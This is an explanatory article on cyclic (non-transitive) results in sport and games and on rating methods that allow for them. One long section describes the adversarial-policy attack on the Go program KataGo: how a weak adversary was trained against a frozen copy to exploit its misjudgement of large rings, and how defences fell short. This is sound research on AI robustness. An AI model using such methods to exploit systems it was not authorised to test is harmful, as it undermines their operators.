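Singh and Davidov's test works much better than counting cycles because it uses the size of every result. In a simulation with 30 competitors, ten games per pair and two built-in cyclic effects, the test detected the effects 82% of the time. Counting three-way cycles detected them only 8% of the time, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate set for both tests.

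Singh and Davidov applied their test to nine seasons of the National Basketball Association (NBA), from 2015–16 to 2024–25, leaving out the season that the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted. The test rejected additive ratings in all nine. The probability of so large a misfit by chance was 0.045 in 2023–24 and below 0.001 in each of the other eight seasons.

A poor fit doesn't prove that the teams form cycles, as Singh and Davidov acknowledge, because results can fail to be additive without being cyclic. Their model also omits home advantage and changes in a team during the season. If a team meets one opponent while its best player is injured and another after the player returns, its results may not fit a single rating, even if neither opponent's style suits it better.

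### Do the same teams form cycles again?

If particular teams have styles that counter one another, the effect should often last from one season to the next. Singh and Davidov removed teams from the league until no three-way cycles were left and called the removed teams "cyclical". They found 12 in 2023–24. The definition is generous because it counts a tied series as a win for either side. Ties are common, since many NBA teams meet only twice in a season and often split the games.

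A cyclical team had a 51% chance of being cyclical again the next season, while other teams had a 39% chance of becoming cyclical. Of the teams that were cyclical in at least one of two given seasons, an average of 31% were cyclical in both. A typical season had about 13 cyclical teams, and the same overlap for two random groups of 13 from a league of 30 would be about 28%.

Singh and Davidov also tested whether teams that were cyclical in one season departed from additive ratings in the next. Across eight comparisons, the test detected a misfit in 2% to 70% of samples drawn from the following season's results, and in six comparisons the rate was below one third. They conclude that knowing which teams are cyclical this year doesn't reliably predict a misfit next year. Additive ratings therefore fit NBA results poorly, but there is little sign of lasting rock-paper-scissors relationships.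 Teams change players and coaches between seasons, so a real cycle might last only one season.

Singh and Davidov also list football among the sports with reported cyclic dominance, citing work by van Ours on long-term rivalries (2024) and on match results in sport more generally (2025). The later paper's title describes non-transitive patterns as "a profitable anomaly". A betting profit would be better evidence than a poor fit, provided the bets were on matches played after someone identified the pattern.

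### Baseball

*The Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) estimates how cyclic Major League Baseball results are. It uses the 2020 to 2025 seasons, in which each pair of teams met about 28 times. The model splits the log-odds for every pairing into a rating part and a cyclic part, and pulls small cyclic effects towards zero unless the data support them.

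The cyclic part makes up an estimated 61% of the total, with a 95% probability that the true figure is between 48% and 73%. But only 55 of the 4,060 individual triples, or 1.4%, had a cyclic effect clearly different from zero.

These figures are compatible, because many small effects can add up to a large total even if few can be detected individually. The total is also uncertain for reasons that the interval may not cover. In a complete table of 30 teams, 93% of the effect of random errors falls on the cyclic part, according to the formula of Strang and colleagues. After 28 games, a pair's win rate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, which is large in a sport where most teams are close in strength. The share can't be negative, so uncertainty about whether small effects exist tends to push the estimate up.

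The 55 triples could include real cycles even though 1.4% is less than the 5% false-alarm rate one might expect. In simulations with ten teams and no real cycles, the model's 95% intervals for the cyclic part contained the true value every time, so they are wider than 95% intervals need to be. However, the triples are not independent evidence. Each pair of teams belongs to 28 triples, so two or three unusual pairings could account for nearly all 55.

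The model also assumes that each team's strength stayed constant over the six seasons. A team that improved would do better against the opponents it mostly met later, and the model would treat the difference as cyclic.

The Los Angeles Dodgers' ranking depends on the choice of model. Standard ratings put the team near the top of the league, but Okahara and colleagues give it a more moderate rating and attribute much of its success to favourable match-ups against most other teams. Cyclic effects must cancel out across a team's opponents, so the Dodgers also have unfavourable match-ups, including those against Houston, Pittsburgh, Boston and Kansas City. The model still makes the Dodgers favourites against nearly every team.

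### Testing for transitivity itself

Most tests assume that results are transitive or additive and check for evidence against this. Finding none may only mean that there were too few games. The test in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) instead assumes that at least one group of three competitors breaks transitivity, and supports a ranking only if the data are strong enough to rule this out.

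For each group of three, the test measures how unlikely the observed results would be if transitivity failed there. The group with the weakest evidence decides the outcome, so one doubtful group can prevent the conclusion that transitivity holds. Toyoda proved that with enough games per pair, the false-alarm rate stays at the chosen level however many competitors there are.

The test needs many games to confirm that three players are transitive. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C in exactly 60% of their games, it needs about 105 games per pair at the 5% level. If each favourite wins 55% of the time, it needs more than 420. With the 28 games per pair in the baseball data, the best team in every group of three would have to win at least 20 of its games against the worst, which would be extraordinary for teams next to each other in the rankings.

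Toyoda tested the method only in simulations. It requires every pair of players to play the same number of games, which happens in few human competitions. Developers of game-playing programs can easily arrange this, and can run enough games to tell a small real advantage from luck.

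## How a weak player can beat a strong one

Some cycles are too large to be luck. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a Go program that plays at a novice's level but won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo, a program far stronger than any human. KataGo's rating didn't rule this out, because a rating summarises results against the opponents a player has met. A player who beats 99 opponents 99% of the time and loses every game to one other still scores 98% on average.

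A player who is stronger on average can still lose to an opponent who exploits one of their weaknesses, even if that opponent is bad at everything else. If nobody else in the field attacks that weakness, the ratings don't reflect it.

### How strong KataGo is

KataGo is an open-source program that learned Go by playing against itself. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then looks ahead from the most promising positions. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

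Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo's strength on a rating scale where the best human had 3,845 points. They put its network at about 2,738 without search, the level of a weak professional, and at about 4,500 with 512 visits per move. They got these figures by adding up rating differences along a chain of programs, starting from one that had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. This method assumes, as they acknowledge, that Elo differences carry over from one pairing to the next, but their own results contradict that assumption.

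A match in July 2026 supports the estimate for ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). But he started with a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points according to the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move, and he still lost the first game badly.

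### The attack on KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, since learning from KataGo's would have taught it to imitate KataGo. When searching ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Its first opponent was an early, weak version of KataGo, and it moved on to a stronger one each time its win rate passed a set threshold.

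The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This worked only when KataGo did little or no search. Wang and colleagues added a rule to prevent the early pass, and the adversary then lost every game. They trained another adversary against the altered program, and it exploited a different weakness. Training it took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo and less than 2% as many games.

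| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used only 600 visits per move. Ten million visits take KataGo more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

Extra search helped KataGo against the adversary much less than ratings would suggest. Wang and colleagues estimate that 50 times as much search adds about 830 Elo points. If that rate held from 4,096 to 10 million visits, KataGo would gain about 1,660 points and the adversary's odds of winning should fall by a factor of about 14,000, but they fell by a factor of 14. The true rating gain may be smaller at such extremes, but it would have to be under 500 points to explain so small a drop.

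KataGo misjudges the safety of large rings of stones. The adversary places a small group where KataGo will surround it, then surrounds KataGo's ring and captures the ring. KataGo often gives itself a 99% chance of winning until a move before the capture. In five games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits, Wang and colleagues returned to the last position where it could still have won and gave it a billion visits, but it chose a losing move every time.

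Such rings are rare in normal play. KataGo's creator, David Wu, guessed that they arise naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online explainer of the attack. Training therefore gave KataGo little practice in handling them, and its usual opponents had no reason to aim for them.

### The cycle of novice, adversary and KataGo

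One of Wang's co-authors, a novice at Go, beat the adversary by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The team also let the public play the adversary on a Go server for a month. After more than 2,300 games, the server ranked it at around 17 kyu, a novice's grade. Novices therefore beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats novices.

The adversary played these games at a disadvantage, because its search still predicted KataGo's replies rather than a human's. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much, since the adversary's skill hardly carried over even to other versions of KataGo. The earlier adversary, which made KataGo pass, beat the newest network in 99.9% of games without search, but its win rate against an older and weaker network fell to about 22% as it trained.

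Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both stronger than any human. Wang and colleagues also cite Timbers and colleagues, whose adversary won 65% of games against a copy of DeepMind's AlphaZero at 800 visits.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on Wang's team, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the server, a version of KataGo. Pelrine also won after giving it a nine-stone handicap. By contrast, Shin, who relied on ordinary good play against a later version, needed to receive two stones.

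In August 2026 Ke Jie, a former world champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, described a similar method in a livestream. According to the Chinese news report *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, 2026), he said people could now beat the best programs by deliberately playing like a fool, even while giving them a nine-stone handicap. He didn't specify which versions of the programs, so his claim is weaker evidence than recorded games.

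### Attempts to remove the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from positions with rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and it lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network that used 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against that network, and it won 47% of 400 games even when the network used 4,096 visits.

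Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For the first defence, they alternated nine times between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. For the second, they built a Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, because Wu had suggested that KataGo's type might have trouble recognising rings. They then trained new adversaries against each program.

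| Defended program | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attacks used rings. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. An adversary that exploited this weakness won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which that version becomes superhuman.

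The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. One new adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Defending against a known attack also took little computing power. Over the nine rounds, the attacks used 18 times as much as the defences. But a defender has to prepare for attacks that nobody has found yet, while an attacker can study the finished program.

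With some exceptions, the programs from the nine rounds can be ranked, because each defended version beat the earlier adversaries and each adversary beat the earlier versions. The cycle appears only when other players are included. Tseng and colleagues report that humans find the later ring attacks about as easy to defend against as the original, so an amateur who loses to every version of KataGo could probably beat most of the adversaries.

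Since changing the type of network didn't help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is training by self-play. A program that plays only copies of itself seldom faces an opponent that exploits a weakness it can't detect. They suggest training against a varied population instead, but didn't test this. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches directly for situations in which an agent plays badly, which takes less computation than training an opponent to find them.

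### What Elo does with such a player

Suppose a field contains a strong player K, a specialist X and 20 ordinary players who are equally good. K beats each ordinary player 99% of the time. X loses to each of them 99% of the time but beats K 97% of the time. Everyone plays everyone else once.

K can expect 20 × 0.99 + 0.03 = 19.83 wins from 21 games, X can expect 20 × 0.01 + 0.97 = 1.17, and each ordinary player can expect 10.5. Fitted Elo ratings must reproduce these totals, so K is rated 483 points above the ordinary players and X 483 below them. This puts K about 970 points above X.

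| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo prediction |
|---|---|---|
| K against an ordinary player | 99% | 94% |
| An ordinary player against X | 99% | 94% |
| X against K | 97% | 0.4% |

Before X joined, K led the ordinary players by 798 points. K's expected losses in 20 games against them were only 0.2, and X adds another 0.97. The formula can't explain the extra losses by giving X a high rating, because X loses to everybody else. Instead, it lowers K's lead over all 20 ordinary players by 315 points, although K plays them exactly as well as before.

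Of the 1,540 groups of three players in the field, only the 20 made up of K, X and one ordinary player form cycles, so counting cycles would barely reveal the problem.

The ratings also depend on how often X plays and against whom.

| X's schedule | K's lead over ordinary players | X's lead over ordinary players | Predicted chance that X beats K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays everyone as often as the others do | 483 | −483 | 0.4% |
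| Plays everyone a tenth as often | 729 | −483 | 0.09% |
| Plays only K | 798 | 1,402 | 97% |

If X rarely plays, K's rating is nearly right for games against ordinary players, but the prediction for K against X gets even worse. This is the usual situation for a specialist, since a program that nobody has attacked has no results against a specialist. If X plays only K, the ratings fit every recorded result and make X the highest-rated player by 604 points. They also give X a 99.97% chance of beating ordinary players, though X nearly always loses to them.

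The real adversary's rating would vary just as widely. Based only on its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, its rating would be above 5,100 on Wang and colleagues' scale, over 1,200 points higher than the best human's. In the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one of the attack's authors made a similar calculation from the adversary's 3.5% win rate against ELF OpenGo. Winning that often against the best human would imply a rating of about 3,245, enough to rank among the world's top 250 players.

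### A reliable defeat proves that play was not optimal

One conclusion about KataGo doesn't depend on ratings at all. If both sides take Black equally often, the argument runs as follows:

1. Go has an equilibrium strategy, possibly a mixture, and no opponent can beat an equilibrium strategy on average.
2. The adversary beats KataGo on average. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games, which luck can't explain.
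3. KataGo's strategy is therefore not an equilibrium strategy, and its play is not optimal.

One opponent that reliably beats KataGo is enough to prove that KataGo is not optimal, even if KataGo could beat a million others every time. An unbeaten record would not prove that a player is optimal, because the player may not yet have faced an opponent that can beat it.

An optimal player doesn't necessarily have a high rating. In rock-paper-scissors, against a field of players who always throw rock, someone who always throws paper gets a much higher rating than someone who plays the equilibrium mixture.

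Wang and colleagues already knew that KataGo had weaknesses, because nobody can calculate perfect play in a game as large as Go. Readers of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* made a related point when they objected to calling a game "solved" just because programs beat every human. But KataGo's weakness was surprisingly large and easy to find. Game theorists measure a strategy's weakness by its exploitability, which is how far its most effective opponent can score above the 50% that optimal play would allow. KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least 47 percentage points, out of a possible 50.

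The proof applies to KataGo as a fixed strategy. A human who kept losing to the same trick would probably change something, but KataGo played its thousandth game the same way as its first. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program that kept learning during a series might be harder to exploit.

### Does the case refute the spinning top?

According to the spinning-top hypothesis of Czarnecki and colleagues, cycles should be rare among the best strategies. Wang and colleagues point out that results involving a program as good as KataGo should then be mostly transitive, but their adversary is a clear exception.

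The conflict is sharpest if Go is a strictly layered game, in which every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one:

1. The adversary beats KataGo, so KataGo can't be in a higher layer than the adversary.
2. Novices beat the adversary, so the adversary can't be in a higher layer than the novices.
3. KataGo beats novices, so the novices can't be in a higher layer than KataGo.
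4. All three must therefore be in the same layer.

The same reasoning applies to anyone who beats the adversary and loses to KataGo, which includes nearly all Go players, from novices to professionals. Go could still be a layered game, but almost all of its players would be in the same layer, so the layers would be useless for ranking them.

Nash clustering is less strict, because a higher cluster only has to break even or better against a lower one as a group. KataGo could belong to a higher cluster than the adversary and still lose to it, if other strategies in KataGo's cluster beat the adversary by enough to compensate. If KataGo were alone in its cluster, it could not lose to an adversary in a lower one.

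The result depends on which players are in the table. In a table of KataGo, a professional, a novice and the adversary, KataGo beats the professional, the professional beats the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, so the equilibrium uses each of these three about a third of the time. They form the top cluster, and the novice is in the second, below the adversary, even though novices beat it. In the 22-player example, all the players are in a single cluster.

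The case counts against the hypothesis only if KataGo is near the top of the game. KataGo may have stood lower than its rating suggested, because the rating came from opponents who didn't attack large rings, whereas the hypothesis concerns all possible strategies, including many that nobody has tried. A program with KataGo's general skill and an amateur's understanding of rings would beat KataGo, the adversary and the novice. It would rank above the whole cycle, as expected if the cycle belonged to the wide part of the spinning top. When Czarnecki and colleagues placed well-known programs on the spinning top, they had to assume that these were close to the best possible.

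This reply is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis much less useful. The proof shows that KataGo isn't perfect, not that it is only middling. If every program with an exploitable weakness counts as middling, there may be no existing Go program good enough to test the hypothesis, and the hypothesis gives no reason to trust ratings among the strongest existing players.

A fairer test would be whether such weaknesses become rarer or harder to find as programs get better at ordinary play. The evidence so far is mixed. More search made KataGo stronger and harder to exploit, but the adversary still won most games at 10 million visits. The defended versions were harder to beat largely because their developers had trained them against this attack.

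## Rating methods that allow for cycles

Researchers have tried to improve on Elo in two main ways. Some still try to predict the result of every pairing, but give each player extra numbers to describe the cyclic part of the results. Others use game theory, models of evolution or voting rules to work out which players matter most, without predicting individual games.

### Multidimensional Elo

Balduzzi and colleagues keep the ordinary rating and add two numbers per player. If one player has rating r₁ and extra numbers x₁ and y₁, and the opponent has r₂, x₂ and y₂, the predicted log-odds of the first player winning are

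(r₁ − r₂) + (x₁y₂ − y₁x₂).

The first bracket is the Elo prediction. The second changes sign when the players swap places, as log-odds must, but it isn't a difference between two scores, so it can represent a cycle. If we plot each player's extra numbers as a point, the second bracket raises that player's predicted chance of beating any opponent who lies less than half a turn anticlockwise around the origin. Three players spaced evenly around a circle therefore each beat the next.

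Two extra numbers per player are enough to fit any three-player table. In the earlier example, where A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 80% and C beats A 60%, the Hodge decomposition gave a cyclic part of 0.880 for each pairing. Placing the three players at evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1.01 reproduces this value. Tables with more players can contain several unrelated cycles and may need four, six or more extra numbers per player.

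For the AlphaGo versions and Zen, multidimensional Elo with two extra numbers picks the right favourite in all three pairings of the cycle:

| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value network against policy network | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Policy network against Zen | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Zen against value network | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.55 |

Across all eight programs, the total error fell from 0.85 to 0.35. But Balduzzi and colleagues tested the formula on the same win rates they had used to fit it, and they used 24 numbers to describe 28 pairings. The test shows that the formula can describe a cycle, but not that it forecasts new games better.

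The rating part of multidimensional Elo can still put players in the wrong order. In the three-player game where player 1 beats both opponents 55% of the time and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time, the method can reproduce all three win rates exactly. But its ratings put player 2 above player 1 by 136 points, because they are averages of log-odds. Adding copies of a player also shifts these averages, so the method isn't clone-proof, as Lanctot and colleagues note.

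A rating method can sort players into types instead of giving them coordinates. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin, 2025) describes one such method, Elo-RCC, which learns players' ratings along with categories that counter one another.

### The disc game and the disc rating

Bertrand and colleagues use a disc game, in which each player has two numbers, u and v, and the log-odds of the first player beating the second are u₁v₂ − v₁u₂. Multidimensional Elo uses the same expression for cycles, but the expression can also describe a ranking, so the disc game needs no separate rating.

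Each player again beats everyone less than half a turn anticlockwise from them. If all the points lie on one side of a line through the origin, the players can be ordered by angle and the results are transitive. If the points surround the origin, the wins form a cycle that includes every player. Bertrand and colleagues proved that, apart from borderline arrangements, every disc game is either transitive or has a cycle of this kind.

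In the transitive case, one can choose the numbers so that every v is positive. Dividing u by v gives a player's strength, and v is their consistency. The predicted log-odds become

consistency₁ × consistency₂ × (strength₁ − strength₂).

If everybody has a consistency of 1, this is the Elo formula. The following numbers fit the three-player game above:

| Player | Strength | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
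| 1 | 1.0 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3.43 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 1.72 |

Player 1 is the strongest but has low consistency, so their games are close to even whoever the opponent is. The order is now correct, unlike with Elo. Other sets of numbers fit these results equally well, so a gap of 0.5 in strength has no meaning by itself.

Any table of log-odds is a sum of disc games, and Bertrand and colleagues proved that at most one of these games is transitive. The disc rating uses the largest. If that game is cyclic, the disc rating gives each player a position on a plane but no ranking.

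To test its predictions, they built artificial tables by mixing an additive game with a cyclic disc game, hid a fifth of the entries and tried to predict them. The next table gives the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) in percentage points.

| Share of the additive game | Elo | Multidimensional Elo, 3 numbers | Disc rating, 2 numbers | Two disc games, 4 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
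| 100% | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| 50% | 19 | 19 | 18 | 5 |
| 25% | 25 | 12 | 11 | 2 |
| 0% | 28 | 7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With an even mixture of transitive and cyclic play, two numbers per player were hardly better than one. Two numbers define a single disc game, which has to be either transitive or cyclic, so it can't represent both halves. Adding a second disc game removed most of the error.

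On tables from real games, the disc rating improved on Elo most in very cyclic games such as Blotto and a simplified form of poker. On tables of random results, extra numbers made predictions worse because they fitted the noise. The extra numbers also did not help in Connect Four or the board game Quoridor, and Bertrand and colleagues could not explain why.

Vadori and Savani later found that the disc rating can fail even when a table has no cycles. The table's transitive disc game can put some players in the wrong order. In rare cases, the table splits into only cyclic disc games, which leaves no ranking.

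### An intransitive Bradley–Terry model

The model that Okahara and colleagues applied to baseball gives every pairing its own cyclic effect. For 30 teams, this adds 406 free parameters to the 29 that describe the ratings, for a total of 435, the same as the number of pairings. Pulling small cyclic effects towards zero keeps the model from reproducing the table of results exactly, including the luck in it.

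Another version of the model can attribute part of the results to known facts about each pairing. Okahara and colleagues applied it to two datasets on animal dominance. It gives the probability that the results meet the weak, moderate or strong condition for transitivity. It also sorts players into ranked blocks, separating them only where the evidence is good enough, and draws a graph of the pairings with a clear favourite. The user sets a limit on the expected share of wrong claims.

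These outputs are useful for judging whether a ranking is justified at all. Calculating them requires repeated random sampling, which is slower, and the model leaves out draws.

### A single list from cyclic results

An organiser may have to publish one list even if the results contain cycles. A natural choice is the list with the best chance of matching a full round of games, with every higher-placed player beating every lower-placed one. Finding it is very slow in general once there are many players. Liu, Chen and Yan (2026), in *Close and Sort*, proved that it is easy if the results form a disc game:

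1. Draw an arrow from the origin to each player's point.
2. Add all the arrows together, and draw one more arrow with the same length as the total but the opposite direction.
3. Starting from the extra arrow, turn anticlockwise and list the players in the order in which their arrows appear.

If the Elo formula holds, this produces the ranking by rating. When there are cycles, it takes the size of each advantage into account. Dividing the log-odds in one of their examples by ten gives four players with these win rates:

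| Pairing | Favourite wins |
|---|---|
| C against A | 92% |
| A against B | 82% |
| A against D | 69% |
| D against C | 65% |
| B against C | 62% |
| B against D | 55% |

The order A, B, D, C ranks the favourite higher in five of the six pairings, but it puts C last even though C nearly always beats A. The method instead gives C, A, B, D, which ranks the favourite lower in two fairly close pairings. The results of a single round of games would match C, A, B, D 3.8% of the time, compared with 0.9% for A, B, D, C.

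Liu and colleagues tried the method on verdicts by ten automated judges about 63 language models, which they divided into 3,600 comparisons of seven models each. About 35% of the comparisons contained a cycle. In those, the method fell short of the best possible list by 44% less than a ranking by average log-odds did. Over all 3,600, however, counting how many opponents each model beat did slightly better.

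Many of these cycles probably arose by chance, because each comparison used only five questions. After Liu and colleagues reduced the results to two numbers per model, only 103 of the 1,249 comparisons with a cycle still had one. The method also requires a result for every pair, which most sports and websites don't have.

### How much cycles help in forecasting tennis

In *Capturing Intransitive Dominance in Tennis Forecasting*, Clegg and Cartlidge (2025) tested whether information about cycles improves forecasts of real matches. They trained a neural network on a graph in which arrows between players represent past results, and tested it on 12,052 professional matches played up to October 2025.

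The network picked the winner 65.7% of the time, no better than Weighted Elo, a version of Elo that also considers how many games each player won within a match. But combining the two forecasts was significantly better than using Weighted Elo alone, and there was some sign of a larger gain where past results formed cycles. The network did worse than a leading bookmaker's odds.

This suggests that the cyclic part of tennis results contains some useful information, but too little to replace an ordinary rating. It is also hard to tell which cycles are real. Clegg and Cartlidge give the example of Rafael Nadal, who won 24 of 40 matches against Roger Federer, who won 19 of 21 against Nikolay Davydenko, who won 6 of 11 against Nadal. A player with a 40% chance of winning each match would still win at least 6 of 11 about a quarter of the time.

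### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues also proposed Nash averaging, which is designed to be unaffected by clones. In an imagined contest, two people each choose a mixture of players, and the payoff is the average log-odds of one person's choice beating the other's. The method finds the Nash equilibrium mixture, choosing the most evenly spread one if there are several, as in Nash clustering. Each player's score is their average log-odds of beating that mixture.

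In a cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A 99% of the time, each player has a weight of 1/3. Adding a copy of C splits C's weight and changes nothing else:

| Player | Weight before | Weight after | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| C | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Copy of C | none | 1/6 | 0 |

Fitted Elo ratings put B 180 points above A after the same change.

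The disadvantage is that a tiny change in the results can cause a large jump in the scores. Balduzzi and colleagues show this by gradually adding a ranking A, B, C to a cycle. At the critical point, C stops being the favourite against A:

| A beats C | A beats B, and B beats C | Weights of A, B and C | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.5% | 81.6% | 0.497, 0.007, 0.497 | 0 |
| 50.5% | 81.9% | 1, 0, 0 | −1.51 |

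In the first row, all three players tie. In the second, A beats both of the others and gets all the weight, so B's score depends only on games against A. B's score therefore drops by the equivalent of 262 Elo points. After 1,000 games between A and C, the standard error of the win rate would be 1.6 percentage points, so chance could easily determine which row applies.

Balduzzi and colleagues proved that if the log-odds are slightly wrong, the resulting mixture is still nearly unbeatable. This is reassuring when choosing a team of players, but it doesn't guarantee that the ranking is reliable.

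Players in the equilibrium always tie, however different their records are. In the 22-player field with a strong player K, 20 ordinary players and a specialist X who beats only K, the equilibrium weights are about 36% for K, 36% for X and 27% shared among the ordinary players. All 22 players score 0, so K, who wins 99% of games against ordinary players, ranks the same as X, who loses 99% of them.

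### The Atari re-evaluation

Copies can also distort the results of a set of tests. In one of Balduzzi and colleagues' examples, programs A, B and C average 86, 85 and 84 points on three tasks. Adding a near-copy of the third task changes the averages to 84, 85 and 88, which reverses the order. Nash averaging can correct for this by treating the tasks as opponents. One side chooses a mixture of programs, and the other chooses a mixture of tasks on which those programs do badly.

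Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to the published scores of 20 competitors, including a human, on 54 Atari video games. They rescaled the scores in each game to run from 0 to 1. The human ranks eighth by ordinary average but is in a five-way tie for first under Nash averaging. They conclude that programs seemed better than humans because the collection has too many games that suit programs and too few that test human skills.

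The result is weaker than it sounds, because it shows the human score tying with the best programs' on just one mixture of games, in which only five of the 54 games had any weight. These five received weight because the programs did badly on them, and no one had shown that they measure general ability best. The comparison also covers only programs published by 2018. A program that outscored the human on every game would rank higher than the human under any mixture.

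Lanctot and colleagues repeated the exercise with eight programs and got a four-way tie, with weight on four games. When they added a human and a program that plays at random, the human joined the tie, one of the programs dropped out of it, and only one of the original four games kept its place among those with weight. In a separate evaluation of language models on eight tasks, 87% of the weight went to the only task in which GPT-4 wasn't first, so GPT-4 tied with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

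Rescaling also matters. Without it, all the weight in the Atari data would go to a skiing game because its scores are large negative numbers.

### Alpha-Rank

Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, rank strategies by how long an evolving population would use them. In the simplest case, the method works as follows:

1. Start with a population in which everyone uses the same strategy.
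2. Occasionally, let one member switch to another strategy at random.
3. Let members copy one another, with successful strategies more likely to spread, until the new strategy has either taken over or died out.
4. Repeat, and rank the strategies by the share of time the population spends on each in the long run.

A setting called α controls how strongly a strategy's success affects how often it is copied. When α is very large, the population moves almost only to strategies that beat its current one. The method calculates the long-run shares directly from the probabilities of moving between strategies, without simulating the population. Rare random switches guarantee that there is only one possible set of shares.

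Take the six-strategy table from the discussion of Nash clusters and remove A, which beats everything. B beats C, C beats D and D beats B. E loses to C and D but beats B, while F loses to all the others. With a very large α, the shares are:

| Strategy | Share of time | Nash cluster after removing A |
|---|---|---|
| C | 40% | First |
| D | 30% | First |
| B | 20% | First |
| E | 10% | Second |
| F | 0% | Third |

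Alpha-Rank therefore separates three strategies that Nash clustering treats as equal. C comes first because only B beats it, and the population often reaches C from D or E. But if A is included, the population ends up on A and stays there, and the other five strategies have shares of practically zero.

Alpha-Rank isn't clone-proof, meaning that adding a copy of one strategy can change the shares of the others. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each has a share of one third. When a copy of C is added, a population using A has two ways to move to C, and B benefits because it beats both copies. B's share rises to 40% and A's falls to 20%. With a very large α, Alpha-Rank also depends only on who wins each pairing, not by how much, so a change in one win rate from 49.5% to 50.5% can alter the ranking completely.

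Its advantage is that it works for games with more than two players or with different roles, where Nash equilibria can be very hard to compute and there may be several. Omidshafiei and colleagues used it on versions of AlphaGo and AlphaZero, poker and simulated football. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) applies it to dynamic games, where it ranks combinations of the players' strategies. The number of combinations grows quickly with each additional player, so the calculation can still become very large.

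### Voting rules

Lanctot and colleagues treat each task as a voter who ranks the programs from best to worst, and combine the votes with rules that political theorists developed for elections. Only the order on each task counts, so scores on different tasks don't have to share a scale. The final standings of a game with several players can also count as a vote.

A candidate who beats every other head to head is called a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century mathematician who studied such elections. When votes form a cycle at the top, there may be none. Lanctot and colleagues compare voting rules by three properties:

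- **Condorcet consistency:** if there is a Condorcet winner, the rule elects it.
- **Clone consistency:** adding near-copies of a candidate doesn't change the order of the others.
- **Population consistency:** a program that wins on each of two separate sets of tasks also wins on the two sets combined.

| Rule | Condorcet | Clones | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, Borda, plurality | no | no | yes |
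| Copeland, Kemeny–Young | yes | no | no |
| Ranked pairs, Schulze | yes | yes | no |
| Maximal lotteries | yes | yes | yes |

Young and Levenglick proved in 1978 that no deterministic rule can have both Condorcet consistency and population consistency. An evaluator must therefore decide whether it is more important to choose the program that beats every rival head to head, or to keep the same winner when combining two sets of tasks that each produce that winner.

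Maximal lotteries avoid the conflict by giving each candidate a probability of winning. The probabilities are the Nash equilibrium of a contest in which the payoff is the difference in votes. In a three-way cycle with equal margins, each candidate gets one third. Lanctot and colleagues obtain a full ranking by removing the winners and repeating, much as in Nash clustering. Unlike Nash averaging, the method counts every task, and the user sets the weights.

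On the Atari data for eight programs, Rainbow came first under all nine rules tested, and only one program changed position relative to the others from rule to rule. Adding the human and the random player hardly affected the order of the original eight. The rankings were therefore much more stable than those from Nash averaging.

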